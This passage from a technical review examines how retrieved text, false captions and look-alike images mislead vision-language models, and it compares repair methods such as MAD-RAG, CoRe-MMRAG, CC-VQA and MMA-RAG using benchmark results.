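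An error in the description is hard to correct because the second call doesn't include the photo. In one case, Qwen3-VL Instruct correctly named a screwdriver when it had the photo and text together, but the two-call method produced the answer that no tool was visible. Keeping the photo available might not prevent such errors. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted a false statement about the image at the start of a model's written reasoning. The models often followed the statement even though they still had the image and could answer correctly without the insertion. With a neutral sentence in the same place, accuracy stayed at 94% to 96%.

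### Newer models

Basavaraj and Chandel also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 of the GIB-200K questions. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% with a correct caption to 60.2% with a false one, and it replaced 34.1% of its correct answers with the caption's false ones. InternVL3, a much older model, did so at almost the same rate.

In other tests, some recent models resisted false text much better. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, added two or three false claims to the captions of 100 scientific charts and asked eight models to describe the charts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the chart rather than the caption on 89% of the false claims. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 74%, and the small Phi-4 Multimodal on 5%. The difference in task may partly explain the contrast with Gemini 3.8 Flash, since a long description gives a model more reason to examine the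 picture than a one-word answer does.

A model that resists a false caption may still invent an answer when it can't read the picture. Oamen and colleagues blurred a chart label that couldn't be worked out from the rest of the chart, then asked about it directly. GPT-5.2 made up an answer 96% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the problem in 71% of cases. A system that falls back on the photo could therefore replace a wrong answer from the text with an invented one.

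Resistance also varies with how the text makes its claim, at least in the older models tested in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The researchers selected 920 questions about photos that all 11 models answered correctly, then had a user argue for a wrong answer. After one such message, average accuracy fell to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.6%, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.4%. GPT-4o kept 79.6% of its correct answers when the user gave reasons but only 26.4% when the user merely insisted. Models may treat a user's insistence differently from a retrieved document, so these figures don't carry over directly to search results.

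*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) partly tests whether newer models still favour text. It covers 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its images are pictures of written passages, not photos. In the main test, a model receives one passage as text and another as an image. The two passages support different answers, and both contradict what the model learned in training. The score runs from −100, when the model only ever follows the text, to 100, when it only ever follows the image.

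On one dataset, GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly balanced between image and text when the image came first, scoring 1.8. When the text came first, it scored 63.4, following the image about four and a half times as often as the text. On a second dataset it stayed nearly balanced in either order, at 4.4 and 6.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image throughout, strongly on the first dataset and slightly to moderately on the second. On the first dataset, 8 of the 13 models switched which form they favoured when the order changed.

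These newer models therefore do not show a general bias towards text, at least when the image itself contains writing. How they would treat a photo of one church beside an article about another was not tested. Their preferences are also hard to control with instructions. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to consider text and images jointly, its score when the image came first rose from 1.8 to 71.3. The instruction was meant to balance the two sources but produced a strong preference for one.

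## Retrieved text that draws attention away from the photo: MAD-RAG and conflict-aware methods

Even relevant retrieved text can lead a model to the wrong answer when it would have answered correctly from the photo alone. In *When RAG Hurts*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked open models questions about photos, first with the photo alone and then with passages labelled as relevant, many of which contained the answer. The passages raised average accuracy, but every model also got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. So some errors after retrieval are not caused by a mismatch between the text and the photo.

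The questions came from InfoSeek, Encyclopedic-VQA and OK-VQA, an older benchmark whose questions about everyday photos require outside knowledge. OK-VQA's labels are loose because any passage that contains the answer counts as relevant. For example, the answer to a question about what it is called when a player misses the ball in the pictured game is "strike", so a passage about a factory strike could count. Some of the failures on OK-VQA may therefore come from mismatched text after all. The labels for the other two benchmarks are more reliable.

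### Less attention to the photo

Each layer of a model updates every text and image token with information from the tokens before it. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each earlier token contributes.

On OK-VQA, adding text reduced the attention that the models' last layer gave to the photo by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. Attention weights must add up to 1, so adding text inevitably takes some weight from the photo. As an invented example, suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over 600 image tokens and 20 question tokens. Adding 400 tokens of text lowers the photo's share from 97% to 59%, a relative fall of 39%, even though the model still gives every token equal weight.

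The second effect is that the retrieved text shifted attention within the photo from the part the question concerned towards the background. Zhao and colleagues support this mainly with attention maps for example photos, so it is less certain than the overall fall in attention to the photo.

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, measured how focused the attention is. If pᵢ is the share of the photo's attention that goes to image token i, and there are n image tokens, the sharpness is

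S = 1 − (−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n.

Sharpness is 1 when all the attention goes to one token and 0 when attention is spread evenly. If four tokens receive shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, sharpness is about 0.32. Sharpness fell when Qwen2.5-VL-7B received retrieved text, so attention became more diffuse, but it did not necessarily move to the wrong place.

Outsiders can't inspect attention in most commercial models, but they can observe which evidence a model uses. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers that cite their sources, reports that GPT-4o used 58.2% of the image documents it received when there were no text documents. Adding a single text document reduced this to 26.25%. These images were retrieved, so the result is only analogous to text drawing attention away from the query photo.

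### Asking the question twice

Zhao and colleagues designed MAD-RAG to counter both effects without further training. In their tests, an ordinary prompt contains the photo, then the question, then the text. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the question's tokens can draw on the photo but not the text. MAD-RAG repeats the question after the text. The second copy can draw on everything before it, while the first still draws only on the photo.

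In each layer, MAD-RAG then mixes the attention outputs of the two copies:

O = α O₁ + (1 − α) O₂,

where O₁ comes from the first copy, O₂ from the second, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The main tests use α = 0.5. In an invented example, the first copy gives 80% of its attention to the photo and 20% to the question. The second gives 20% to the photo, 70% to the text and 10% to the question. The mixture gives 50% to the photo, 35% to the text and 15% to the question.

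The earlier paper *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models* argues the opposite, that models use retrieved text too little, partly because they attend too much to the image. Its method, ALFAR, therefore moves attention from the photo to relevant parts of the text. It also weighs the model's parametric knowledge against the text when choosing each word of the answer.

The table shows the percentage accuracy that Zhao and colleagues measured for two of their four main models. The text they gave the models consisted of the relevant passages, so these results exclude search errors.

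| Model | Condition | OK-VQA | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | photo only | 61.7 | 17.6 | 8.0 |
| | photo and text | 65.5 | 53.9 | 44.0 |
| | with ALFAR | 65.3 | 53.2 | 38.7 |
| | with MAD-RAG | 70.2 | 63.1 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | photo only | 61.9 | 25.2 | 19.6 |
| | photo and text | 63.8 | 82.2 | 45.7 |
| | with ALFAR | 63.6 | 82.4 | 48.1 |
| | with MAD-RAG | 64.9 | 83.3 | 48.4 |

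MAD-RAG raised LLaVA's accuracy by 4.8 to 9.2 points over ordinary use of the same text, but Qwen's by only 1.1 to 2.7. It also improved seven other models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.5V, by 0.2 to 8.4 points on all three benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-13B took about 10% longer to answer with MAD-RAG.

ALFAR lowered LLaVA's accuracy on InfoSeek by more than five points, which is evidence against the view that models generally need to attend more to the text. But on the same benchmark, it raised Qwen's accuracy almost as much as MAD-RAG did, although the two methods shift attention in opposite directions. ALFAR's other component may account for that gain.

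### What the repair rate measures

Zhao and colleagues also tested MAD-RAG on questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly from the photo alone but incorrectly once it had the retrieved text. They report that MAD-RAG corrected 74.68% of these failures on OK-VQA, 70.18% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 44.44% on InfoSeek. Ordinary retrieval scores zero on this set by definition, so a change to the prompt could raise the score but not lower it.

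On InfoSeek, the set of questions that LLaVA answered correctly from the photo alone but got wrong with the retrieved text is also small. It contains at most 8.0% of the questions, because LLaVA answered only that share correctly from the photo alone. MAD-RAG corrected 44.44% of the set, which adds at most 3.6 points, but its total gain was 6.2 points. At least 2.6 points must therefore come from questions that LLaVA got wrong both with and without the text, where the text had not displaced a right answer.

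Much of LLaVA's gain also came from the wording of the prompt. On OK-VQA, repeating the question without mixing attention raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.7%, and mixing added only another 0.6 points. Moving the question after the text raised accuracy to 68.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repeating the question made almost no difference, moving it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and mixing supplied nearly all of the small gain. Developers using a closed model can repeat the question but can't mix attention, so they can't use the part of MAD-RAG that produced most of Qwen's gain.

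MAD-RAG also helped when the passages came from an ordinary search. LLaVA answered 24.2% of InfoSeek questions correctly with one passage found by a CLIP search, but only 9.9% with five, hardly more than with no text. MAD-RAG raised these figures to 27.3% and 21.2%. It reduced the harm from the extra passages, but using just the first passage would still have been more accurate than using all five.

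MAD-RAG can fail when the model already attends to the wrong part of the photo. In some of these cases, the retrieved text had supplied the right answer regardless of the photo, and mixing in the misplaced attention made the answer wrong. MAD-RAG also doesn't check whether a passage is about the entity in the photo. For Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, the prompt included an instruction to "try to answer it anyway" if the text didn't help, which discourages abstention.

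### Comparing the model's answer with the retrieved one

Other methods look for a knowledge conflict and ask the model to resolve it. *CoRe-MMRAG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about an aircraft's first flight. The model correctly answered 20 December 1957 from its parametric knowledge, but changed its answer to 29 August 1970 after reading retrieved text.

CoRe-MMRAG makes two comparisons. One is between the model's own answer and the answer based on the evidence. The other concerns which of five retrieved Wikipedia entries to use, since the entry whose picture best fits the photo may not be the one whose text best fits the question. A single prompt takes the model through four steps:

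1. It answers from parametric knowledge.
2. It chooses the most relevant entry, judging picture and text together.
3. It answers from that entry.
4. It compares the two answers, decides which is more credible and gives a final one.

Qwen2-VL-7B chose the right entry for 50.1% of InfoSeek questions when it judged picture and text together, compared with 46.7% using text alone and 45.6% using pictures alone. When the model answered directly from five entries, its accuracy was 40.9% on InfoSeek and 17.9% on Encyclopedic-VQA. Applying the four steps to the same entries raised accuracy to 42.9% and 20.1%, without any training.

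Tian and colleagues then trained the model on cases where only one source led to the right answer, or where only the picture or only the text identified the right entry. The trained system reached 46.5% on InfoSeek and 27.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA. Plain retrieval reached 43.0% and 24.3% when they trained it too, so the like-for-like gains are 3.5 and 2.9 points. The gains reported in the abstract, 5.6 and 9.3 points, match the difference between the trained system and untrained plain retrieval.

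Without training, the four steps raised accuracy on InfoSeek from 56.4% to 59.4% when the right article was the first search result. When the right article was missing from all five results, accuracy was 16.7% with the four steps, 16.6% with plain retrieval and 16.4% with no search. The method therefore improved the use of good evidence but did almost nothing in the traveller's situation, where the right article was absent. In that situation, the fourth step has to choose between a guess and a fact about another church, and CoRe-MMRAG has no option to abstain.

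### Using visible features to settle a conflict

CC-VQA, the method by Hong and colleagues that checks retrieved descriptions against the photo, gives the model a reason to prefer one answer to another. The model first writes a short article containing its own answer and supporting background. It then explains which visible features connect this article and each of three retrieved passages to the photo. Finally, it summarises the features on which the four texts disagree. For a photo of a mushroom, the texts might give different names because they describe different stems, so the model would use the summary to focus on the stem.

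CC-VQA also scores each sentence in the text by its average similarity to the photo and to a clearer version of the question. It then numbers the tokens in low-scoring sentences in steps of 0.5 instead of 1, so the model treats these sentences as if they were shorter. It uses the same scores to adjust how much each source influences the model's choice of words.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the same search results, CC-VQA was more accurate than plain retrieval, scoring 45.1% versus 41.8% on InfoSeek and 36.1% versus 31.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA. On a sample of 10,000 InfoSeek questions, the full method gained 3.6 points, and comparing visible features contributed 1.9 of them.

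Hong and colleagues also counted the answers that retrieval made wrong (the "harmful ratio") and the ones it corrected (the "helpful ratio"). The harmful ratio fell from 10.53% with plain retrieval to 7.69% with CC-VQA, and the helpful ratio rose from 16.82% to 18.63%. The direction of these changes is more informative than their size, because the denominators are unclear. If both ratios were shares of all questions, plain retrieval would have raised accuracy by about 6 points, but the reported gain on InfoSeek is 18 points.

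When Hong and colleagues inserted the right passage among the three, CC-VQA raised accuracy from 55.3% to 66.5%, a gain of 11.2 points and about three times the gain with ordinary search results. Like CoRe-MMRAG, CC-VQA seems to help most when the right evidence is mixed with distractions. It could still help the traveller if the article describes a roof unlike the one in the photo. But there may be no conflict to find if the text mentions no visible feature that differs, or if the model itself mistakes the village church for the larger one.

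Both methods also depend on recognising a real conflict. In *REAL*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that many apparent conflicts are just differences in names or keywords. They count a conflict only when two statements about the same necessary step in the reasoning can't both be true. If a question asks for the nationality of a painting's artist, two passages conflict when one calls the artist Italian and the other Spanish, but not when one places the painting in Italy and the other calls the artist Spanish. Under this definition, an article on a Roman fort wouldn't conflict with a photo of the lake beside it, as in RETINA, because the two names belong to different steps.

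They trained a model to identify these steps before judging whether the evidence conflicts, which improved its judgements by an average of 14.68% over Qwen3-VL-8B. To resolve a conflict, their system also runs the model with the pieces of the photo shuffled, which makes the model rely more on the text. The system then lowers the scores of words that score highly in this second run, particularly those involved in the conflict.

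### Whether attention causes the errors

The drop in attention to the photo may not cause the wrong answers. Jung and Wang compared cases in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly with retrieved text and cases in which the text turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The amount and sharpness of attention to the image were statistically indistinguishable in the two groups. They conclude that the model is effectively blind to the image in both and often succeeds by copying from the right place in the text. The drop could also be a harmless effect of a longer prompt. In either case, developers can't use the amount of attention to identify which answers are wrong.

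A stronger test is to restore the model's attention to the image and see whether accuracy recovers. Jung and Wang's method, BAIR, measures how much a model attends to the image when the text is absent, then moves attention back towards that level when the text is present. It also reduces the weight given to the beginning and end of the text, where attention tends to concentrate.

On satellite images, SkySenseGPT-7B was right 68.9% of the time without text and 65.7% with one correct paragraph and four irrelevant ones. BAIR raised this to 66.3% and MAD-RAG to 66.2%, so each recovered less than a fifth of the loss. On photos of people at work, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used pronouns that matched the person shown 84.9% of the time without text, 84.3% with text, 84.4% with text and MAD-RAG, and 88.6% with text and BAIR. BAIR did more than undo the harm from the text here, since accuracy was higher than without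 text.

Targeted changes can have much larger effects. Each layer computes attention in several parallel units called heads. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) identifies heads in LLaVA-NeXT that favour either the image or learned facts when the two conflict. Strengthening the heads that favour learned facts and weakening those that favour the image raised the share of answers that matched learned facts to 74%, while the reverse lowered it to 16%. Suppressing the image heads' attention to the image did not change accuracy on POPE, the yes-or-no test of object recognition, so these heads seem to matter for resolving conflicts rather than for recognising objects.

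*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) likewise finds that only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads are necessary for learned knowledge to override an image, in tests mainly about colour. An average over all heads, such as the one Zhao and colleagues report, could easily miss a change in so few heads. But neither of these studies involves retrieved text.

### When a model keeps what it remembers

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) did add text in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*. They gave seven open models a false statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked a question about the same entity. The question either named the entity or showed a photo of it. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the entity and could state the true fact. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which each of three models gave the remembered answer.

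| Model | Building's country: named | Pictured | Artist of a work: named | Pictured | Year a building was completed: named | Pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 37.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 52.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8 | 98.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 | 56.3 | 68.8 |

The models generally kept the remembered answer more often when they saw a photo than when they read a name, though the larger Gemma-3-27B showed little difference. Resistance also depended on the fact in question. For a building's completion year, which the traveller asked about, four of the seven models kept the correct remembered year over a false one in fewer than 2% of cases with a photo.

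To explain the difference between names and photos, Paraselli and colleagues changed the models' internal processing in three ways:

- They switched off feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately and help to recall facts. With photos, this moved the models' preference towards the text. With names, it had much less effect.
- They prevented the tokens for the entity from attending to the false statement. With names, this moved the preference strongly towards the remembered answer. Restoring the feed-forward blocks' normal outputs removed most of that shift, which indicates that attention to the text works by suppressing recall. With photos, blocking attention changed little.
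- They copied the photo's representation from a late layer, where the model has worked out what it shows, into the first layer. The models then gave the remembered answer about as rarely as they did with names.

These interventions are good evidence that attention can change answers, and they suggest that a model recognises a pictured entity too late for the text to suppress what the model learned in training. But Zhao and colleagues describe a different failure. In these experiments, attention to the text overrides a fact the model learned in training, and the photo weakens that effect. The order of the prompt also differs. Paraselli and colleagues put the text before the photo, so the photo's tokens could attend to it, whereas Zhao and colleagues put the photo first, which prevented this.

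Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap between names and photos, which remained between 16 and 31 percentage points for the three models. Replacing the entity's name in the false statement with a photo had more effect. With the same photo as in the question, the models followed the statement almost as often as they did with names, but a different photo of the same entity had a weaker effect.

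## Similar-looking photos given as evidence: MRAG-Bench and selective image search

Some systems give the model the pictures a search returns, with or without text. These pictures can help when the query photo shows its subject badly, for instance from above or half hidden. But the model first has to work out what each picture shows and whether it is the same thing as in the query photo, which is hard when the wrong pictures show look-alikes.

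*MRAG-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,353 multiple-choice questions and 16,130 images. In four of its nine scenarios, the photo shows its subject from an unusual angle, from far away, partly hidden or cropped. Four more concern things that have changed, such as a building still under construction, a damaged car, a keyboard with a key missing or a fruit that has gone bad. The ninth asks which region of the world an object comes from.

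The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with the photo alone, with the top five results of a CLIP search, and with five correct pictures that the researchers chose by hand. Questions about missing parts had only one extra picture. Random guessing would score 24.8%.

| | Photo only | Retrieved pictures | Correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.5 | 61.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
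| Gemini Pro | 61.7 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9 | 63.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 59.0 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.3 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 56.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.0 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| Mantis-8B (SigLIP) | 45.0 | 39.6 | 48.9 |
| VILA1.5-13B | 43.7 | 35.5 | 47.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | 43.5 | 40.4 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 43.4 | 34.7 | 50.3 |
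| Mantis-8B (CLIP) | 40.8 | 36.9 | 44.7 |
| Idefics2-8B | 31.0 | 30.2 | 37.0 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 26.8 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

Retrieved pictures lowered the accuracy of nine of the ten open models, by 0.9 points (Idefics2) to 8.7 points (DeepSeek-VL). The exception, OpenFlamingo, did little better than guessing in any condition. The other nine models all improved with correct pictures, so they could use extra images but were misled by wrong ones.

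In one example, the photo shows a 2012 Chevrolet Silverado 1500 with an extended cab. The search returned two pictures of that truck and three of close variants. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave identified the truck correctly from the photo alone, but switched to one of the variants, the 2007 Classic, when given the retrieved pictures. Gemini Pro switched from a wrong variant to the right truck.

All four commercial models scored higher with the retrieved pictures, but people improved far more. People also started from a much lower score, which left them more room to improve. A fairer comparison is the gain from retrieved pictures as a share of the gain from correct ones. That share was 69% for people (22.9 of 33.2 points), 44% for Gemini Pro, and only 5% for GPT-4o.

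In one scenario, which asks about missing parts, correct pictures lowered the accuracy of all four commercial models. GPT-4o fell from 47.6% to 31.0%, while people improved from 58.8% to 83.3%. If the question is about missing keys on a keyboard, the correct picture might show a complete keyboard, and a model that reads the keys from that picture instead of the photo will find none missing.

### Choosing which pictures to pass on

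A system can try to filter out the wrong pictures before the model sees them. In *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the system should rank pictures by usefulness instead of similarity. In their example, a similarity search selects a picture of a dog of the wrong breed because that dog and the one in the original photo both have their tongues out.

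They define the usefulness of a picture c for a question q as the change it makes to the model's probabilities for each possible answer y:

U(c) = Σ_y P(y | c, q) log [P(y | c, q) / P(y | q)].

Under this definition, a misleading look-alike can rank above a helpful picture, because a shift toward the wrong answer also counts as useful. Suppose a model initially gives the right breed a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. A picture that moves these to 0.9 and 0.1 has a usefulness of 0.23, while a look-alike that moves them to 0.1 and 0.9 has a usefulness of 0.55. Luo and colleagues exclude such cases from their proofs by assuming that no candidate is harmful.

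Their practical method prompts a small model to judge whether each picture helps answer the question, then ranks the pictures by the score the model gives to the word "True", without using the formula. The table shows MRAG-Bench accuracy for five open models newer than those Hu and colleagues tested. The last three columns each show results with five pictures.

| Model | Photo only | Chosen by CLIP similarity | Chosen by usefulness | Correct pictures |
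|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 59.1 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5 | 58.0 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 56.8 | 58.2 | 63.9 | 59.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.9 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 47.6 |

Choosing pictures by usefulness beat choosing them by CLIP similarity by 4.2 to 6.9 points. However, Luo and colleagues had added the correct pictures to the candidates, so a good ranking could always find some, which is not guaranteed in an ordinary search. They report that results stayed stable in a further test with only retrieved pictures, but a later study found a smaller benefit under that condition.

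### When none of the pictures is right

*SieveVL* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on MRAG-Bench with the model's reasoning mode switched off. The study used the benchmark's own CLIP search results and added no correct pictures. For 597 of the 1,353 questions (44%), none of the five retrieved pictures was correct.

Overall, giving the model the top three pictures raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 57.1%. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 64.3% on the 756 questions with at least one correct result, and fell from 50.1% to 48.1% on the other 597. This drop could be chance, since the margin of error for a similar comparison on these questions is about 3.5 points either way. Incorrect results therefore harmed the newer model much less, if at all, than they harmed most of the open models from 2024.

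Peng and colleagues also used several rerankers to choose three of the five pictures. With Luo and colleagues' default method, Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.3%, only 1.2 points more than with CLIP's order. Peng and colleagues' own small reranker, SieveVL, raised accuracy to 59.0%. On the 597 questions without a correct picture, accuracy with SieveVL was 51.1%, 3 points higher than with CLIP's choice but not reliably higher than with no pictures.

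When a correct picture was available, a much larger reranker, with about 8 billion parameters, kept one among the three 97.8% of the time, compared with 93.0% for SieveVL. But overall answer accuracy was slightly lower than with SieveVL, at 57.7%. Nearly all of the difference came from questions with no correct picture, where accuracy with the larger reranker was 48.4%. Recall doesn't cover these questions, so a system's builders could improve it without reducing this kind of error.

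The obvious remedy is to withhold the pictures when none is good enough, but a score trained only for ranking can't show this. A common training method, which Peng and colleagues use in their main version, minimises

L = −log [exp(s₊) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)],

where s₊ is the score of the correct picture and the sum covers all the candidates. Adding the same number to every score leaves L unchanged. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 are therefore equivalent to scores of −1, −2 and −3, and no fixed threshold separates good sets of pictures from bad ones.

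Peng and colleagues trained another version of the reranker with an extra candidate that stands for using no picture and always scores 0. To reduce the loss, the reranker has to score useful pictures above 0 and useless ones below it. When every picture scored below 0, the system withheld them all. This reduced the image data the model processed by 12.5%, but accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 58.1% when the same version always gave the model three pictures.

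### Deciding whether to use the search

The same decision arises when a system searches the web. In *Reverse Image Retrieval Cues Parametric Memory in Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Moor and Leskovec (2024) ran each photo through Google's image search and gave the model a screenshot of the results, with pictures and captions. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 1,650 InfoSeek questions from 39.2% to 46.9%. The screenshots helped the model identify what the photo showed, and it could then answer these factual questions from parametric knowledge, even though the screenshots did not contain the answers.

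The benefit depended on the subject. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 59.3% on buildings but fell from 54.7% to 47.3% on food. Each category has 150 questions, so the fall amounts to 11 questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that search may hurt performance on common foods and animals, which a model can often recognise without help.

They also found it hard to improve on always searching, and some simple algebra shows why. Let B be the share of questions that the search helps and H the share that it harms. Suppose a system correctly ignores the search for a fraction r of the harmed questions but also ignores it for a fraction f of the helped ones. Compared with always using the search, its accuracy changes by

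rH − fB.

If search helps four times as many questions as it harms, ignoring some search results improves accuracy only if the system ignores them for harmed questions at more than four times the rate it does for helped ones. For example, a system that ignores the results for half of the harmed questions would lose accuracy if it also ignored them for more than an eighth of the helped ones.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, propose a method called MMA-RAG for making this decision. It uses the same kind of screenshot and sorts questions by four possible outcomes:

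- The model is wrong with or without the screenshot.
- The screenshot helps, turning a wrong answer into a right one.
- The screenshot harms, turning a right answer into a wrong one.
- The model is right with or without the screenshot.

To predict the outcome, the system runs the model twice, once with the photo and question alone and once with the screenshot added. From each run it takes two hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the model's layers compute. One comes from the last step of writing the answer, and the other is an average over the image at a middle layer. A small neural network, trained on 1,000 to 3,740 examples per benchmark, uses all four lists to predict one of the four outcomes.

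The system then follows one of two rules. The cautious rule uses the screenshot only if the classifier predicts that it will help. The liberal rule uses it unless the classifier predicts harm. The two rules differ only when the prediction is "wrong either way" or "right either way". If those predictions were always correct, both rules would be equally accurate, so any difference in accuracy comes from the classifier's mistakes.

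MMA-RAG doesn't avoid any searches, because the classifier needs hidden states from a run with the screenshot. In effect, it chooses between two answers the model has already produced.

### What the classifier gained

The table shows percentage accuracy for three open models, as judged by another language model. All the prompts included a few worked examples.

| Model | Condition | InfoSeek | OK-VQA | Encyclopedic-VQA |
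|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2-8B | no search | 14.2 | 58.7 | 12.7 |
| | always search | 17.2 | 56.7 | 14.1 |
| | MMA-RAG | 20.3 | 60.1 | 14.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | no search | 8.5 | 46.0 | 6.3 |
| | always search | 17.5 | 56.6 | 12.5 |
| | MMA-RAG | 18.1 | 58.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | no search | 15.9 | 58.5 | 14.1 |
| | always search | 23.3 | 62.2 | 19.8 |
| | MMA-RAG | 23.9 | 62.4 | 20.0 |

On OK-VQA, always searching lowered Idefics2's accuracy from 58.7% to 56.7%. MMA-RAG raised it to 60.1%, which is 3.4 points better than always searching but only 1.4 points better than never searching. The comparison also depends on the prompt. Idefics2 scored 53.8% with no search when the prompt had no worked examples, so always searching would look helpful against that baseline.

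With Qwen2-VL, the classifier added 0.2 to 0.6 points over always searching, which is roughly ten questions or fewer on each benchmark. Du and colleagues suggest that the gains on OK-VQA and Encyclopedic-VQA are small because searching harms only a small share of questions. The gains would be just as small if the classifier often missed the harm, so testing this explanation requires the actual share, which they don't report.

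The scores do set a lower limit on how often searching harmed Idefics2's answers on OK-VQA. MMA-RAG can beat always searching only by rejecting harmful screenshots, so searching must have harmed the answers to at least 3.4% of the questions, or about 170 of 4,989. The true share may be much higher. Du and colleagues also tested P(true), which decides whether to search based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. It scored only 49.1%, worse than both always and never searching. If P(true) was choosing between the same two sets of answers, at most 49.1% of questions were answered correctly both with and without searching. Searching would then have harmed the answers to at least 58.7 − 49.1 = 9.6% of all questions.

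The hidden states from the text mattered more than those from the image. With Idefics2 on OK-VQA, a classifier using only the text states reached 59.9%, and one using only the image states reached 58.6%, compared with 60.1% for the classifier using both. Both single-source classifiers beat always searching, but the image-only one did no better than never searching. The classifier may therefore rely more on signs of the model's confidence in its answers than on whether the retrieved pictures match the photo.

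The cautious rule did better on OK-VQA, and the liberal one did better on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA. Du and colleagues attribute this to OK-VQA questions relying more on common knowledge, while questions in the other two rely more on identifying a particular entity. This explanation fits Idefics2 better than Idefics3, because searching lowered Idefics2's accuracy on OK-VQA but raised Idefics3's by 10.6 points. A developer would need a sample of real users' questions to choose between the rules.

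Neither rule lets the system abstain, and on InfoSeek, Idefics2 with MMA-RAG still got about four in five questions wrong. The classifier has a category for questions that the model will get wrong either way. Replying "I don't know" to the questions it puts in that category could prevent some hallucinations, but Du and colleagues measure only accuracy.

MMA-RAG also accepts or rejects the whole screenshot, so rejecting one look-alike discards any good matches beside it. MMAgent-R² instead compares the photo with each candidate separately.

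### The horehound example

Du and colleagues illustrate a harmful search with a photo of a plant and a question about its family. Without the search, the model correctly answered Lamiaceae, the mint family. When the search supplied pictures of horehound, which looks similar, the model answered that the plant was in "the horehound family". They present this as an example of evidence that looks right but is about the wrong thing.

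The pictures may well have shown the wrong species, but horehound also belongs to the mint family, Lamiaceae. Kew, the botanic gardens in London, lists the horehound genus, *Marrubium*, under Lamiaceae. CNGB's *Marrubium vulgare*, a database entry on white horehound, places the genus in the same family, within the tribe Marrubieae. Some plants in two other genera, *Ballota* and *Lycopus*, are also called horehound, and both genera are in the mint family.

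The evidence was therefore good enough to answer the question. A model that misidentified the plant as horehound but then named horehound's family would have been right. The model instead turned the plant's name into a family name, so part of the error was confusing taxonomic levels. Ignoring the screenshot would fix this case, but so would asking the model which family horehound belongs to.

If the question were instead about the species or whether the plant is safe to eat, an answer based on a look-alike could be wrong even if the model got the taxonomy right. Whether a mismatched picture does harm therefore depends partly on how specific the question is.

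### Using similar pictures to expose errors

Similar pictures can also be useful because they differ from the photo. *Retrieve-then-compare mitigates visual hallucination in multi-modal large language models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model tends to make the same mistake about similar images. If the model gives a word a high score for several similar pictures, including some that the word doesn't fit, the word may be a shared hallucination. If the word's score drops when another picture replaces the photo, the word is more likely to describe something specific to the photo.

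Their example is a photo of a grey frog that LLaVA-1.5 called green. When they replaced the photo with similar pictures, the average score for "grey" fell from 13.3 to 7.9. The score for "green" stayed above 12 even for two pictures with no green frog in them.

Their method, retrieval contrastive decoding, finds two similar pictures in a collection of about 113,000. At each step of writing the answer, it runs the model separately on the photo, on each similar picture and on a copy of the photo with so much noise added that nothing is visible. It then changes the score of each candidate word to

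s = s_photo + a (s_photo − s_similar) + b (s_photo − s_noise),

where s_similar is the average score for the similar pictures. The noise term reduces the scores of words that the model favours whatever the image shows. The weights a and b change at each step. When the model is unsure what it sees, a rises and b falls.

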